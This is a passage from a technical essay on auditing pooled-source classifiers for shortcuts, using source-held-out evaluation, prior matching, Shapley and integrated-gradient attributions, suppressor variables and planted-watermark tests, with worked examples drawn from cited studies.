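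Verma then split the corpus by subject. The training set had genuine articles on politics and fake ones from three subjects, and the test set had genuine world news and fake articles from the other three. The best linear classifier had an F1 of 0.9905 on a random split and 0.8067 on this one.

But the share of fake articles in the test set had also changed, from 46.1 to 11.9 per cent. To separate the two effects, Verma used prior-matched evaluation, which restores the original share of positives (the prior) before computing the score. It works as follows. Keep all P positives in the test set, and choose the reference share π, here 0.461. Draw

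P(1 − π)/π

negatives at random, compute F1 on this smaller set, and average over repeated draws. In this case, that meant keeping about 1,310 fake articles and drawing about 1,530 of the 9,700 genuine ones. (If a test set has too many positives, one draws from the positives instead.) The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427, so matching the prior recovered 13.6 of the 18.4 points lost.

Verma therefore attributes most of the collapse to the changed prior and a threshold that no longer suits it. That is fair as an account of what matching recovers, but the answer depends on which change one makes first. If the detector catches a share r of the positives and wrongly flags a share f of the negatives, its precision is

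πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On the random split, the published counts give r = 0.988 and f = 0.006. On the topic-disjoint split, r is 0.950 and f is about 0.055. Combining each pair of error rates with each prior gives four values of F1:

| Share of fake articles | Error rates from the random split | Error rates from the topic-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| 46.1 per cent | 0.990 | 0.943 |
| 11.9 per cent | 0.973 | 0.807 |

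The new prior alone would have caused a drop of less than 2 points, and the new error rates alone a drop of about 5. Most of the 18-point drop came from the two changes acting together. The detector wrongly flagged genuine articles nearly ten times as often as before, and there were now many more genuine articles for each fake one. So I wouldn't assume the drop is mostly harmless because it is described as "mostly prior shift".

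Average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each positive, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. This metric doesn't depend on a threshold, but it does depend on the prior, although Verma presents the fall as a genuine loss of discrimination that the prior doesn't affect. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the prior, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. This is a real loss, since the share of fake–genuine pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.05 to 1.3 per cent, but the detector still ranked the articles very well.

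A larger model did worse. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had an F1 of 0.9993 on the random split and 0.259 on the topic-disjoint one, where it called about 77 per cent of the genuine articles fake. Its AUC was still 0.965, so an audit that reported only the AUC would have missed how badly the detector performed at its actual threshold. Matching the prior raised its F1 only to 0.689. The validation data came from the training subjects, and the F1 there was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the problem.

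The genuine articles in both the training and test sets of the topic-disjoint split come from Reuters, so the split does not fully separate sources. A detector that has learned the agency's style can still use it on the test set, which may be why the ranking worsened so little. Splitting by date had the same problem, and it reduced performance very little once the prior was matched.

To test the detectors on text that didn't come from Reuters, Verma trained them on all of ISOT and ran them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political claims rated by fact-checkers. The AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every detector was less accurate than labeling all the claims real would have been. LIAR's claims average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 400, so the format may account for some of the failure. Still, this result and the subject-field result together make it hard to believe that the detectors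 had learned much about truth.

### Hospital signatures in cancer slides

Cancer researchers have a similar problem with The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with tissue slides from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the hospital each slide came from. The average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standard methods of evening out the stain colours reduced the AUC only modestly.

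Holding out one hospital at a time works poorly here, because many hospitals contributed few patients or hardly any of one class. Howard and colleagues instead grouped the hospitals into three folds, without splitting any hospital between folds. They used quadratic programming to find the grouping that minimised the sum of squared class imbalances between folds under this constraint. For 32 of 58 prediction tasks, the folds were as well balanced as in ordinary cross-validation. Seven tasks had serious imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

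With whole hospitals held out, the AUC was on average 0.069 lower than under ordinary cross-validation. The networks had beaten chance on 56 tasks under ordinary cross-validation, but on 20 of these they no longer did detectably better than chance. Both procedures used three folds, so a difference in the amount of training data is unlikely to explain the drop.

Performance hardly fell for predictions with a known basis in the tissue, such as a tumour's grade or whether a breast cancer is lobular or ductal. For predicting the genetic ancestry of breast-cancer patients, it fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is chance. Hospitals differ greatly in their patients' ancestry, so a network can predict ancestry from a hospital's staining. Two markers of colon cancer that other studies had confirmed on outside data remained detectable, which suggests that the split is a reasonable guide to which results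 will hold up in external testing.

Howard and colleagues note that if a real biological association exists at only one hospital, holding out that hospital removes the association from training, and the network will fail on it. A drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the network used staining or some other artefact.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, try to get more direct evidence by including only part of a hospital's data in training. They first train a network to tell two kinds of lung cancer apart without any slides from the target hospital. Then they add that hospital's slides of one cancer only to the training data and test again. If the network learns about cancer, the extra slides should do little harm. If it learns to recognise the hospital, it will tend to label all of that hospital's slides as the cancer it saw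 there in training.

In their worked example, the network first misclassified 48 of the target hospital's 256 test images of one cancer. After they added the hospital's slides of the other cancer, it misclassified 198. Errors on the added cancer fell from 149 of 257 to 2. They repeated the procedure with three networks, five combinations of hospitals and each cancer in turn, running each version five times. The average error on the cancer they hadn't added rose in all 30 comparisons, by 7 to 57 percentage points.

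The results are very consistent, but they have a second possible explanation. The slides from the other hospitals were evenly divided between the two cancers, so adding slides of one cancer made the training set unbalanced. This may have led the network to favour the more common class at every hospital. The test images came only from the target hospital, so the results can't distinguish this bias from recognition of the hospital. One could check by adding the same number of slides from a different hospital, or by looking for the same rise in errors at the other hospitals. With such a control, the method would be especially useful for pools in which many sources have only one class.

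### When the new source may simply be harder

Scores can also fall on a held-out source because the task is harder there. A method that needs no training is a useful comparison because it can't have learned anything specific to the training sources.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) made this comparison for routers, which decide whether a small, cheap language model can handle a question or a larger one should answer it. The trained router was a logistic regression that used a numerical representation of the question to predict whether the small model would answer correctly. The alternative was the average log-probability the small model gave to the words of its answer, which is higher when the model is more confident.

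The router's training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its average AUC across three small models was 0.662 on MMLU-Pro and 0.546 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. The log-probability's AUC rose from 0.681 to 0.782. The small models' mistakes were therefore, if anything, easier to predict on TriviaQA, so the router's drop must come from what it had learned.

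Nguyen suggests that the router had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question are easy. This need not be a shortcut created by pooling, since some subjects really are harder for a small model. The router was also a simplified version of RouteLLM and learned from a single benchmark. A router trained on several might do better.

Training on more sources doesn't always improve performance on a held-out one, though. When Ong Ly and colleagues added X-rays from the National Institutes of Health to a Boston training collection, the AUC on a third collection, from Stanford, fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The AUC on test patients from the training collections stayed at 0.85.

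They also propose a way to estimate the AUC on outside data when none is available. They train a second model on inputs with the pixels, words or time steps shuffled, which destroys most of the medically useful structure, and subtract the amount by which this model beats chance from the ordinary AUC. The estimates averaged 0.64, close to the actual 0.68, but for one set of heart recordings the estimate was 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70. I would treat a low estimate as a warning and still try to find another source.

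### Shortcuts that the sources share

Leave-one-source-out evaluation has a serious blind spot, which is easy to see in the four-source example. When A is held out, B still has the marker S and is 80 per cent positive, so the model learns that S means "positive". It calls every item in A positive and is right 90 per cent of the time. The same happens with B, and the mirror image happens with C and D:

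| Held-out source | What the model calls every item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 90 per cent |
| B | positive | 80 per cent |
| C | negative | 90 per cent |
| D | negative | 80 per cent |

The mean is 85 per cent, the same as the accuracy on the pool. An auditor who expected shortcuts to lower the mean would conclude that there are none, even though S determines every decision.

If a fifth source is added in which every item has S but only 10 per cent are positive, the model trained on the original pool labels every item positive and is right 10 per cent of the time. The changed prior explains part of this low score, but matching it to the pool's even split raises accuracy only to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A model that uses only G would be right on 70 per cent of the items in each of the five sources. Leave-one-source-out evaluation on the original pool would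 have ranked the model with S higher, by 85 per cent to 70.

Researchers often reproduce this failure with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three versions of the data, two in which the colour usually agrees with the label and one in which it usually disagrees. Standard methods stay accurate when tested on either of the first two but fail on the reversed one. The gap shrinks considerably when the training data include another reversed version. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the colour agrees with the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent of the time in testing. Ordinary training gives 27 per cent accuracy and the best method in the comparison gives 45 per cent,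 both below the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing.

Real datasets share shortcuts too, such as patient position in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 X-rays. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage, all trained on the same dataset, SQuAD. They ranked the models by how much accuracy each lost on questions where known shortcuts, such as choosing the answer nearest to words from the question, don't work. They then checked whether tests on five other datasets produced the same ranking.

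Some of the other datasets revealed models' reliance on shortcuts better than SQuAD's own validation set, but SearchQA and NaturalQuestions did worse. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, SQuAD scored 0.70, SearchQA 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the other datasets, these models also relied on the shortcuts, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA did so about five times as much as a SQuAD-trained model. Yet TriviaQA was among the best datasets for exposing shortcuts in other models, so how well a dataset works for training doesn't show how useful it will be for testing.

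If an auditor already suspects a shared marker, they can hold out together all the sources that have it. In the four-source example, this means training on C and D and testing on A and B. S is absent from all the training items, so the model can't learn to use it. But only 15 per cent of the training items are positive, so the model calls everything negative and is right on 15 per cent of the test items. This low accuracy comes from the class imbalance, not from S. Weighting the two classes equally in training makes the model classify every item by G, and its accuracy is then 70 per cent, which is its real skill without the marker.

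### Why transfer doesn't identify genuine signals

Testing on a held-out source would separate genuine signals from shortcuts if only the genuine signals transferred to new sources. Causal theory makes a related prediction, that features that cause an outcome will keep their relationship with it when other things change. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, including income, voting, diabetes and hospital mortality. Each task divided naturally into domains, such as racial groups for diabetes.

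For each task, they used existing research to select the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a broader set that plausibly influences it. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and on all the available features. Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical error, in both the training domains and the new ones. Their accuracy also generally dropped no more in the new domains than the accuracy of models trained only on causal features. The only exception was hospital mortality, where the model with causal features had a smaller drop because it always predicted the more common outcome.

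Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks that had such features. For example, diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, so high blood pressure helps predict who has diabetes even though it doesn't cause it.

The result arose partly because the causal sets were often tiny. In two hospital tasks they had 5 features out of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the majority label. A stable feature can still carry too little information to be useful. But Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random feature subsets per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were all in a task about predicting students' answers, where leaving out the skill being tested improved transfer, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

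This doesn't mean that shortcuts are harmless. High blood pressure is a consequence of diabetes, but its link with the label comes from the disease, so it counts as a genuine signal here. These datasets also weren't assembled from sources with opposite labels. The study does undermine the inference from "this feature helps on new data" to "this feature reflects what causes the outcome". The reverse inference is no safer, given Howard and colleagues' point about biology found at only one hospital.

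Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation. If the domains differ only in how common each type of case is, and cases with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome everywhere, then the best decision for each type is the same in all domains. A model that has learned these decisions from all the features will do well in any of them. The four-source example nearly meets this condition. An item with both S and G is positive with probability 0.95 in A and 0.90 in B, so "positive" is the best guess in both. In the fifth source, an item with the same two features is positive with probability 0.21, so the rule that transferred perfectly among the first four sources is wrong for most such items.

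## Choosing what the attribution ranking should measure

Holding out sources shows how well a detector does on new data, but not which features it relies on. Auditors usually use an attribution ranking to identify those features, but the ranking depends heavily on the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some disagreement is unavoidable because no method can meet every reasonable requirement at once. But much of it arises because the methods measure different things, so it makes sense to decide what to measure before computing a ranking.

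### Four measures of importance

**Linear weights.** In a linear model, a feature's weight is the change in the output when the feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so it depends on the unit. Measuring a text's length in thousands of characters instead of characters makes its weight a thousand times larger but doesn't change the model's predictions. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting solves this problem, but a neural network has no single weight per feature.

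**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's performance depends on a feature. One shuffles the feature's values among the examples and records how far the score falls. The model isn't retrained, so the result doesn't show how well a model could do without the feature. In the four-source example, shuffling S lowers accuracy from 85 to 50 per cent, but a model retrained on G alone would reach 70 per cent.

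**Shapley values** divide a single prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among cooperating players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which their arrival raises the profit. In a model, the features are the players, and v(T) is the output when only the features in a set T are available. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

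φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T of the other features. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins T. The first is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i in a random order. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this example and its output with no features available.

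The number of terms in the sum grows quickly with the number of features. For one of the 30 linguistic features in Pudasaini and colleagues' text detectors, the sum has more than 500 million terms. Software such as SHAP therefore samples the feature sets or uses faster calculations available for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

**Integrated gradients** also divide up a single prediction, but they require a model with gradients, such as a neural network. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the example x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

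IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The gradient at the example can be misleading because a network's output often levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, which makes the feature x look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients attribute the full 0.993 to x.

For a linear model, a feature's integrated gradient is its weight times the difference between its value and its value in the reference input. The most common type of Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the reference set. The two methods therefore differ only in the baseline they use in the four-source example.

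### Leaving a feature out

The Shapley formula uses the model's output when some features are missing, but most models require a value for every input. Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing features from randomly chosen examples, while conditional Shapley values use only examples that match the available features. The two agree when the features are independent, which is rare in real data, especially in pooled datasets.

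Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small example. The model is f = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is always an exact copy of x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an example where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Available features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
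| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders. In the marginal column, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so both values are 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂.

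Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake because observing an input is different from setting it. An item with S is more likely to have G, since both are more common in sources A and B, but setting S in the model's input doesn't change G. They argue that an explanation of the model should describe the effect of setting its inputs, as the marginal values do. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed because it treats correlations between features as causal effects.

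The main objection to marginal values is that they rely on inputs that may never occur. If the features are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, the calculation may require the model's output for a ten-year-old with a licence. No training data constrain that output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers exploited this. They took models that decided entirely by sensitive features such as race, and changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The marginal values then gave race no credit.

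Conditional values can also expose proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a lender's decisions follow race through another variable, such as neighbourhood. If the model does not take race as an input, the marginal value for race would be zero, but the conditional value would not. The paper describes serious problems with both approaches, including that conditional values require a further model of how the features relate to one another.

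Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they test each approach where they expect it to do well. For the first test, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the feature with the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ordered the features by their marginal values. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that is true to the model.

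The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to select one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. A biologist looking for candidate genes wants an explanation that is true to the data, and doesn't much care which of several correlated genes the regression selected. But when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal values spread the credit as well, so the advantage of conditional values came partly from the choice of model.

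Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that sets inputs as the marginal approach does but averages only over realistic combinations. This blocks the manipulation described above. But it can't settle the dispute when features are exact copies. With x₂ set to 1, the only realistic input also has x₁ = 1, so the compromise gives each feature 0.25, as the conditional approach does.

Marginal values are the better choice for a shortcut audit. The audit has to establish whether the model uses information about the source, and conditional values do not separate this from whether the information is present. Suppose a model uses only G. For an item with both cues, the marginal values are 0 for S and 0.85 for G, while the conditional values are 0.12 and 0.73. S gets conditional credit only because it tends to occur in the same sources as G. In a pooled dataset, almost every feature typical of a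 source would get some credit this way.

Conditional values also depend on which unused features the auditor includes in the explanation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, though not to the model, it received credit and the other features lost some. This effect can be large enough to hide a shortcut. In the model with S and G, for an item with both cues, S has a conditional value of 1.61 and G has 0.97. If the auditor adds an unused marker that occurs on exactly the same items as S, such as a prefix in the file name, S and the prefix get 0.87 each and G gets 0.85. S loses nearly all of its lead over G, although the model hasn't changed.

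The objection about unrealistic inputs is also weaker here than elsewhere. A marker from source A on content typical of source C may be very rare in the pool, but a new source could easily contain that combination, so the auditor wants to know how the model responds to it. Other combinations are impossible, and for those a neural network's marginal values are somewhat suspect.

A report that says a ranking "used SHAP" should also say whether the Shapley values were conditional or marginal. The original SHAP paper defined the conditional version and approximated it with the marginal one, and SHAP for decision trees offers both. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tabular data, and they point out that a Shapley value is not fully defined until one states the version.

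### The reference set

An attribution compares an example with something, and a different comparison can reverse the ranking. Take an item from source A that has both S and G. Its marginal Shapley values are

3.47 × (1 − average of S) and 1.69 × (1 − average of G),

where the averages come from the reference set. In source A, every item has S, and 66 per cent have G. The table gives the values for five reference sets:

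| Reference set | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| Source A | 0 | 0.58 |
| Source B | 0 | 0.64 |
| Source C | 3.47 | 1.12 |
| Source D | 3.47 | 1.05 |

All five rows are correct for the same item and model. S explains much of why the item scores higher than a typical item in the pool, but it can't explain why the item scores higher than others from A, since they all have S too. Chen, Covert and colleagues make the same point about mortality predictions, where the explanation of an older man's risk depends on whether he is compared with the whole population or with other older men.

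A shortcut audit needs the whole pool as its reference, preferably with the same number of items from each source. A reference set from a single source hides every marker that is constant in that source. This can happen by accident, because people often use a small sample to save computing time. If a file lists the sources one after another, its first hundred rows may all come from one source. The items should therefore be drawn at random from each source.

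Comparing each item with its own source gives a useful second ranking, which shows what the model uses to separate items within a source. In the four-source example, the average size of the attribution is then 0 for S and 0.78 for G, so G ranks first. Presenting this ranking as evidence that the model doesn't use S would be a serious error.

A reference of zero is common, often because it is the software's default. Multiplying a feature's value by its weight also compares it with zero. But zero may have no particular meaning. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Likewise, S contributes 3.47 to every item in A, but would contribute 0 if the dataset recorded "marker missing" instead. With the pool average as the reference, it contributes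 1.73 under either coding.

For images, a reference of zero usually means a black picture. Integrated gradients assigns no attribution to a pixel that matches the reference, because the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If one hospital's X-rays had a black border, the border could reveal the hospital and still get no attribution. Averaging the results over several real reference images from each source avoids this.

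### The output and the score

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up a number, and most classifiers produce several that one could choose. The logistic regression in the four-source example has three: the sum, the probability and the decision. For an item with both cues, and the whole pool as reference, the marginal Shapley values are:

| Output | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| Sum before conversion | 1.73 | 0.85 |
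| Probability | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Decision (1 for positive, 0 for negative) | 0.50 | 0 |

S is about twice as important as G for the sum, nearly three times as important for the probability, and the only feature that matters for the decision.

Permutation importance depends on the score in the same way. Shuffling S lowers accuracy by 35 points and AUC from 0.90 to 0.60. Shuffling G doesn't change accuracy, but it lowers AUC from 0.90 to 0.85 because G affects the order of the items. Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use G.

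The threshold matters too, and many detectors use a strict one to limit false alarms. If the model called an item positive only when the probability was above 0.8, an item would need both S and G to be called positive. Accuracy would be 77.5 per cent, and shuffling G would now lower it by 10 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for S. It is therefore best to compute the ranking for the output and threshold that people will use, and to add the AUC as a check for features that affect the scores without changing decisions.

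The ranking also depends on how the values are averaged. For a linear model with the whole pool as reference, a feature's positive and negative marginal values cancel out, so their plain average over the pool is exactly zero. Most rankings instead average the absolute values, which shows how strongly a feature moves the output but not in which direction. A ranking should therefore also show whether each feature pushes the output towards the positive or the negative class.

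### Features that share the credit

Source markers usually occur together. A benchmark's template may put a fixed opening phrase, a numbered list of options and a particular pattern of line breaks on the same items. Several features in a sparse autoencoder may also respond to the same template. Ranking features individually can then miss a shortcut that dominates the model's behavior.

If ten identical copies replace S in the four-source example, the model's predictions depend only on the sum of the copies' weights, so any weights that add up to 3.47 fit the data equally well. A ridge penalty, which discourages large squared weights, favors equal weights because they have the smallest sum of squares. Under a weak penalty, each copy therefore gets about 0.35. G keeps its weight of 1.69 and now ranks first, with an average attribution of 0.85 compared with 0.17 for each copy.

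The model makes the same decisions as before, and the copies determine all of them. Permutation importance doesn't reveal this either. Shuffling one copy changes an item's sum by at most 0.35, but every item is at least 0.89 away from the threshold, so no decision changes. The loss in accuracy is zero for each of the ten copies and for G. Measured one at a time, no feature seems to matter, even though the model is right on 85 per cent of the pool.

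A lasso penalty, which discourages large absolute weights, causes a different problem. All ways of dividing 3.47 among the copies have the same cost, as long as no weight is negative, so the fitting procedure may give everything to one copy. That copy ranks first and the other nine get nothing. An auditor who removed it and retrained the model would find another copy in its place. (With features that are merely similar, the choice can also change from one training run to the next.)

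Attributing to groups of features solves this problem. The auditor puts all ten copies in one group and shuffles them in the same new order. Accuracy then falls by 35 points, as it did for S. For Shapley values, the group becomes a single player that is either available or missing. Grouping also avoids impossible inputs in which some copies of a marker are present and others are absent.

In a linear model, the marginal values within a group can be added up, which gives 10 × 0.17 ≈ 1.73. The addition has to come before taking absolute values, because two features in a group may push the same item in opposite directions. Their effects then partly cancel, and adding the absolute values would overstate the group's importance.

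Deciding which features to group takes some judgement. Correlation across the pool is a reasonable start, but a low cut-off is risky because genuine cues also correlate with markers when the sources have different shares of positives. In the four-source example, the correlation between S and G is 0.28. A group containing both would rank first, but its rank would not be informative. It is safer to group features that occur in the same sources and plausibly come from the same construction step, such as a template or a file conversion, and to keep plausible genuine cues separate.

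Group size also affects the ranking. A large group can come first because it contains many weak features, so if fifty markers are ranked as one group, the fifty genuine cues need to be grouped too for a fair comparison. Sarpong and Commey include the grouping in their reporting checklist because attributions to single words and to whole phrases, for example, are not comparable unless readers know how one maps onto the other.

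### Features that correct for the source

A source marker can rank high without being a shortcut. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. The best linear model subtracts the second channel from the first, which leaves the signal. Both channels get equally strong weights, although the second contains nothing about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

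In another of their examples, the best combination of the two channels gives the useless channel twice the weight of the useful one. This combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the useful channel alone and 0.04 for the useless one. Scaling changes the ranking here too. The useless channel varies much less, so multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation puts the useful channel first again, by 1.81 to 0.77.

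In a pooled dataset, the disturbance can be an offset that depends on the source. Suppose two hospitals contribute the same number of X-rays, and half of each hospital's patients have pneumonia. Let x₁ be the brightness of the lungs. Pneumonia adds 1 to x₁, its absence subtracts 1, and one hospital's scanner adds 10 to the brightness of the whole image. Let x₂ be the brightness of an empty corner of the image, which is 10 at that hospital and 0 at the other. The model x₁ − x₂ gives +1 for every patient with pneumonia and −1 for everyone else, so it classifies every patient correctly.

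The corner identifies the hospital perfectly but carries no information about pneumonia. With the whole pool as reference, the average size of its marginal Shapley value is still 5, the same as for the lungs. Shuffling the corner's values lowers the accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. An auditor who saw an empty corner at the top of the ranking would probably suspect a shortcut and delete the corner. A linear model with only x₁ would then do far worse, because the scanner's offset is much larger than the effect of the disease.

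Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list permutation importance, Shapley values and integrated gradients among many other methods that can give credit to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that several methods can't give a suppressor zero importance when it correlates with another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that a high attribution for a protected attribute, such as gender, doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" it, since the model may only be removing that attribute's influence from other features.

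Whether the model uses the corner depends on what "uses" means. If the hospital replaced its scanner, the lungs and the corner would both change, and the model's output would stay the same. But if someone edited only the corner, the output would change by up to 10. The model therefore depends on the corner, and it would fail at a third hospital whose scanner brightened the lungs but left the corners dark. The attribution can't show whether the model treats the corner as evidence of pneumonia.

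For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues suggest checking each feature's covariance with the model's output. The covariance is 0 for the corner and 1 for the lungs, so it separates the correction from the signal. Brain researchers use this check. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, reports these covariances instead of the model's raw weights.

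The check can't replace the marginal attribution because, like conditional values, it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. In the four-source example, the covariance with the model's sum is 0.99 for S and 0.67 for G, but a marker that the model ignores would also get 0.99 if it occurred on the same items as S. In ordinary least-squares regression, the features' covariances with the output are proportional to their covariances with the label, so they describe the data rather than how the model combines its inputs.

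Marginal attribution and covariance with the output are most useful together. A source feature with high marginal attribution and almost no covariance is probably a correction. If both are high, the feature may well be a shortcut. If only the covariance is high, the feature correlates with something the model uses, but the model doesn't use the feature directly.

The two roles can also cancel out. Suppose that pneumonia is more common at the hospital with the brighter scanner, so that the offset itself helps predict the label. The best model's sum might then be β × signal + γ × offset, plus a constant. In terms of the measured features, this is

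β(x₁ − x₂) + γx₂ = βx₁ + (γ − β)x₂.

The corner's weight is now the difference between its value as a clue to the hospital, γ, and the correction it has to make, β. If the two are equal, the weight is zero and the corner ranks last. The model still uses the hospital's pneumonia rate, but it now gets that information from the uncorrected brightness of the lungs, which looks like a reasonable feature.

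## Testing attribution methods on planted shortcuts

Even a well-chosen attribution method can give misleading results on a particular detector. This is hard to notice with real data, because nobody knows for certain which features the detector uses. An auditor can test the method by planting a shortcut, which means adding a marker to some of the training examples. The auditor trains one model on data where the marker predicts the label and another on data where it doesn't, then computes attributions for both. If the method works, it should give the marker far more credit in the first model than in the second.

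Many demonstrations of attribution methods include only a model that relies on the shortcut. They show that a method highlights the shortcut in that model, but not whether it would also highlight the same marker in a model that ignores it.

### The watermark on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known discovery of a shortcut by attribution. The paper applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. LRP works backwards through a model's layers to divide its output among the inputs. For some horse pictures, it assigned most of the credit to the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

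They then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They also tested a deep neural network on the same collection. Its attributions pointed to the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, turned the watermark story into a controlled experiment. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the last version none did. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version (five on each of five random splits) and tested every network on all three. The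 average AUCs were:

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced data, where the watermark is unrelated to the animal. It fell less on data without watermarks, presumably because a watermark that is absent from every picture can't make the networks rank a cat above a dog.

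Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which approximates Shapley values using gradients) and two variants of LRP. They computed attributions for each test picture with and without the watermark, and divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of how the network had been trained. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps.

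The watermark's presence in the test picture explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2 or 3 per cent. These figures combine pictures with and without the watermark, and training made almost no visible difference for the clean ones, so training may explain a larger share among watermarked pictures alone. The small difference between the two kinds of network was in the right direction for all five methods. Still, someone looking at a single map could not tell which kind of network it came from.

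When the comparison includes the networks trained without watermarks, the training data explain more, between 8 and 31 per cent. This doesn't help anyone find shortcuts, because the watermark received the most attribution in those networks. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test data, so the watermark must have affected their outputs, and the attribution isn't entirely wrong. But high attribution can come from a feature that merely disturbs a model.

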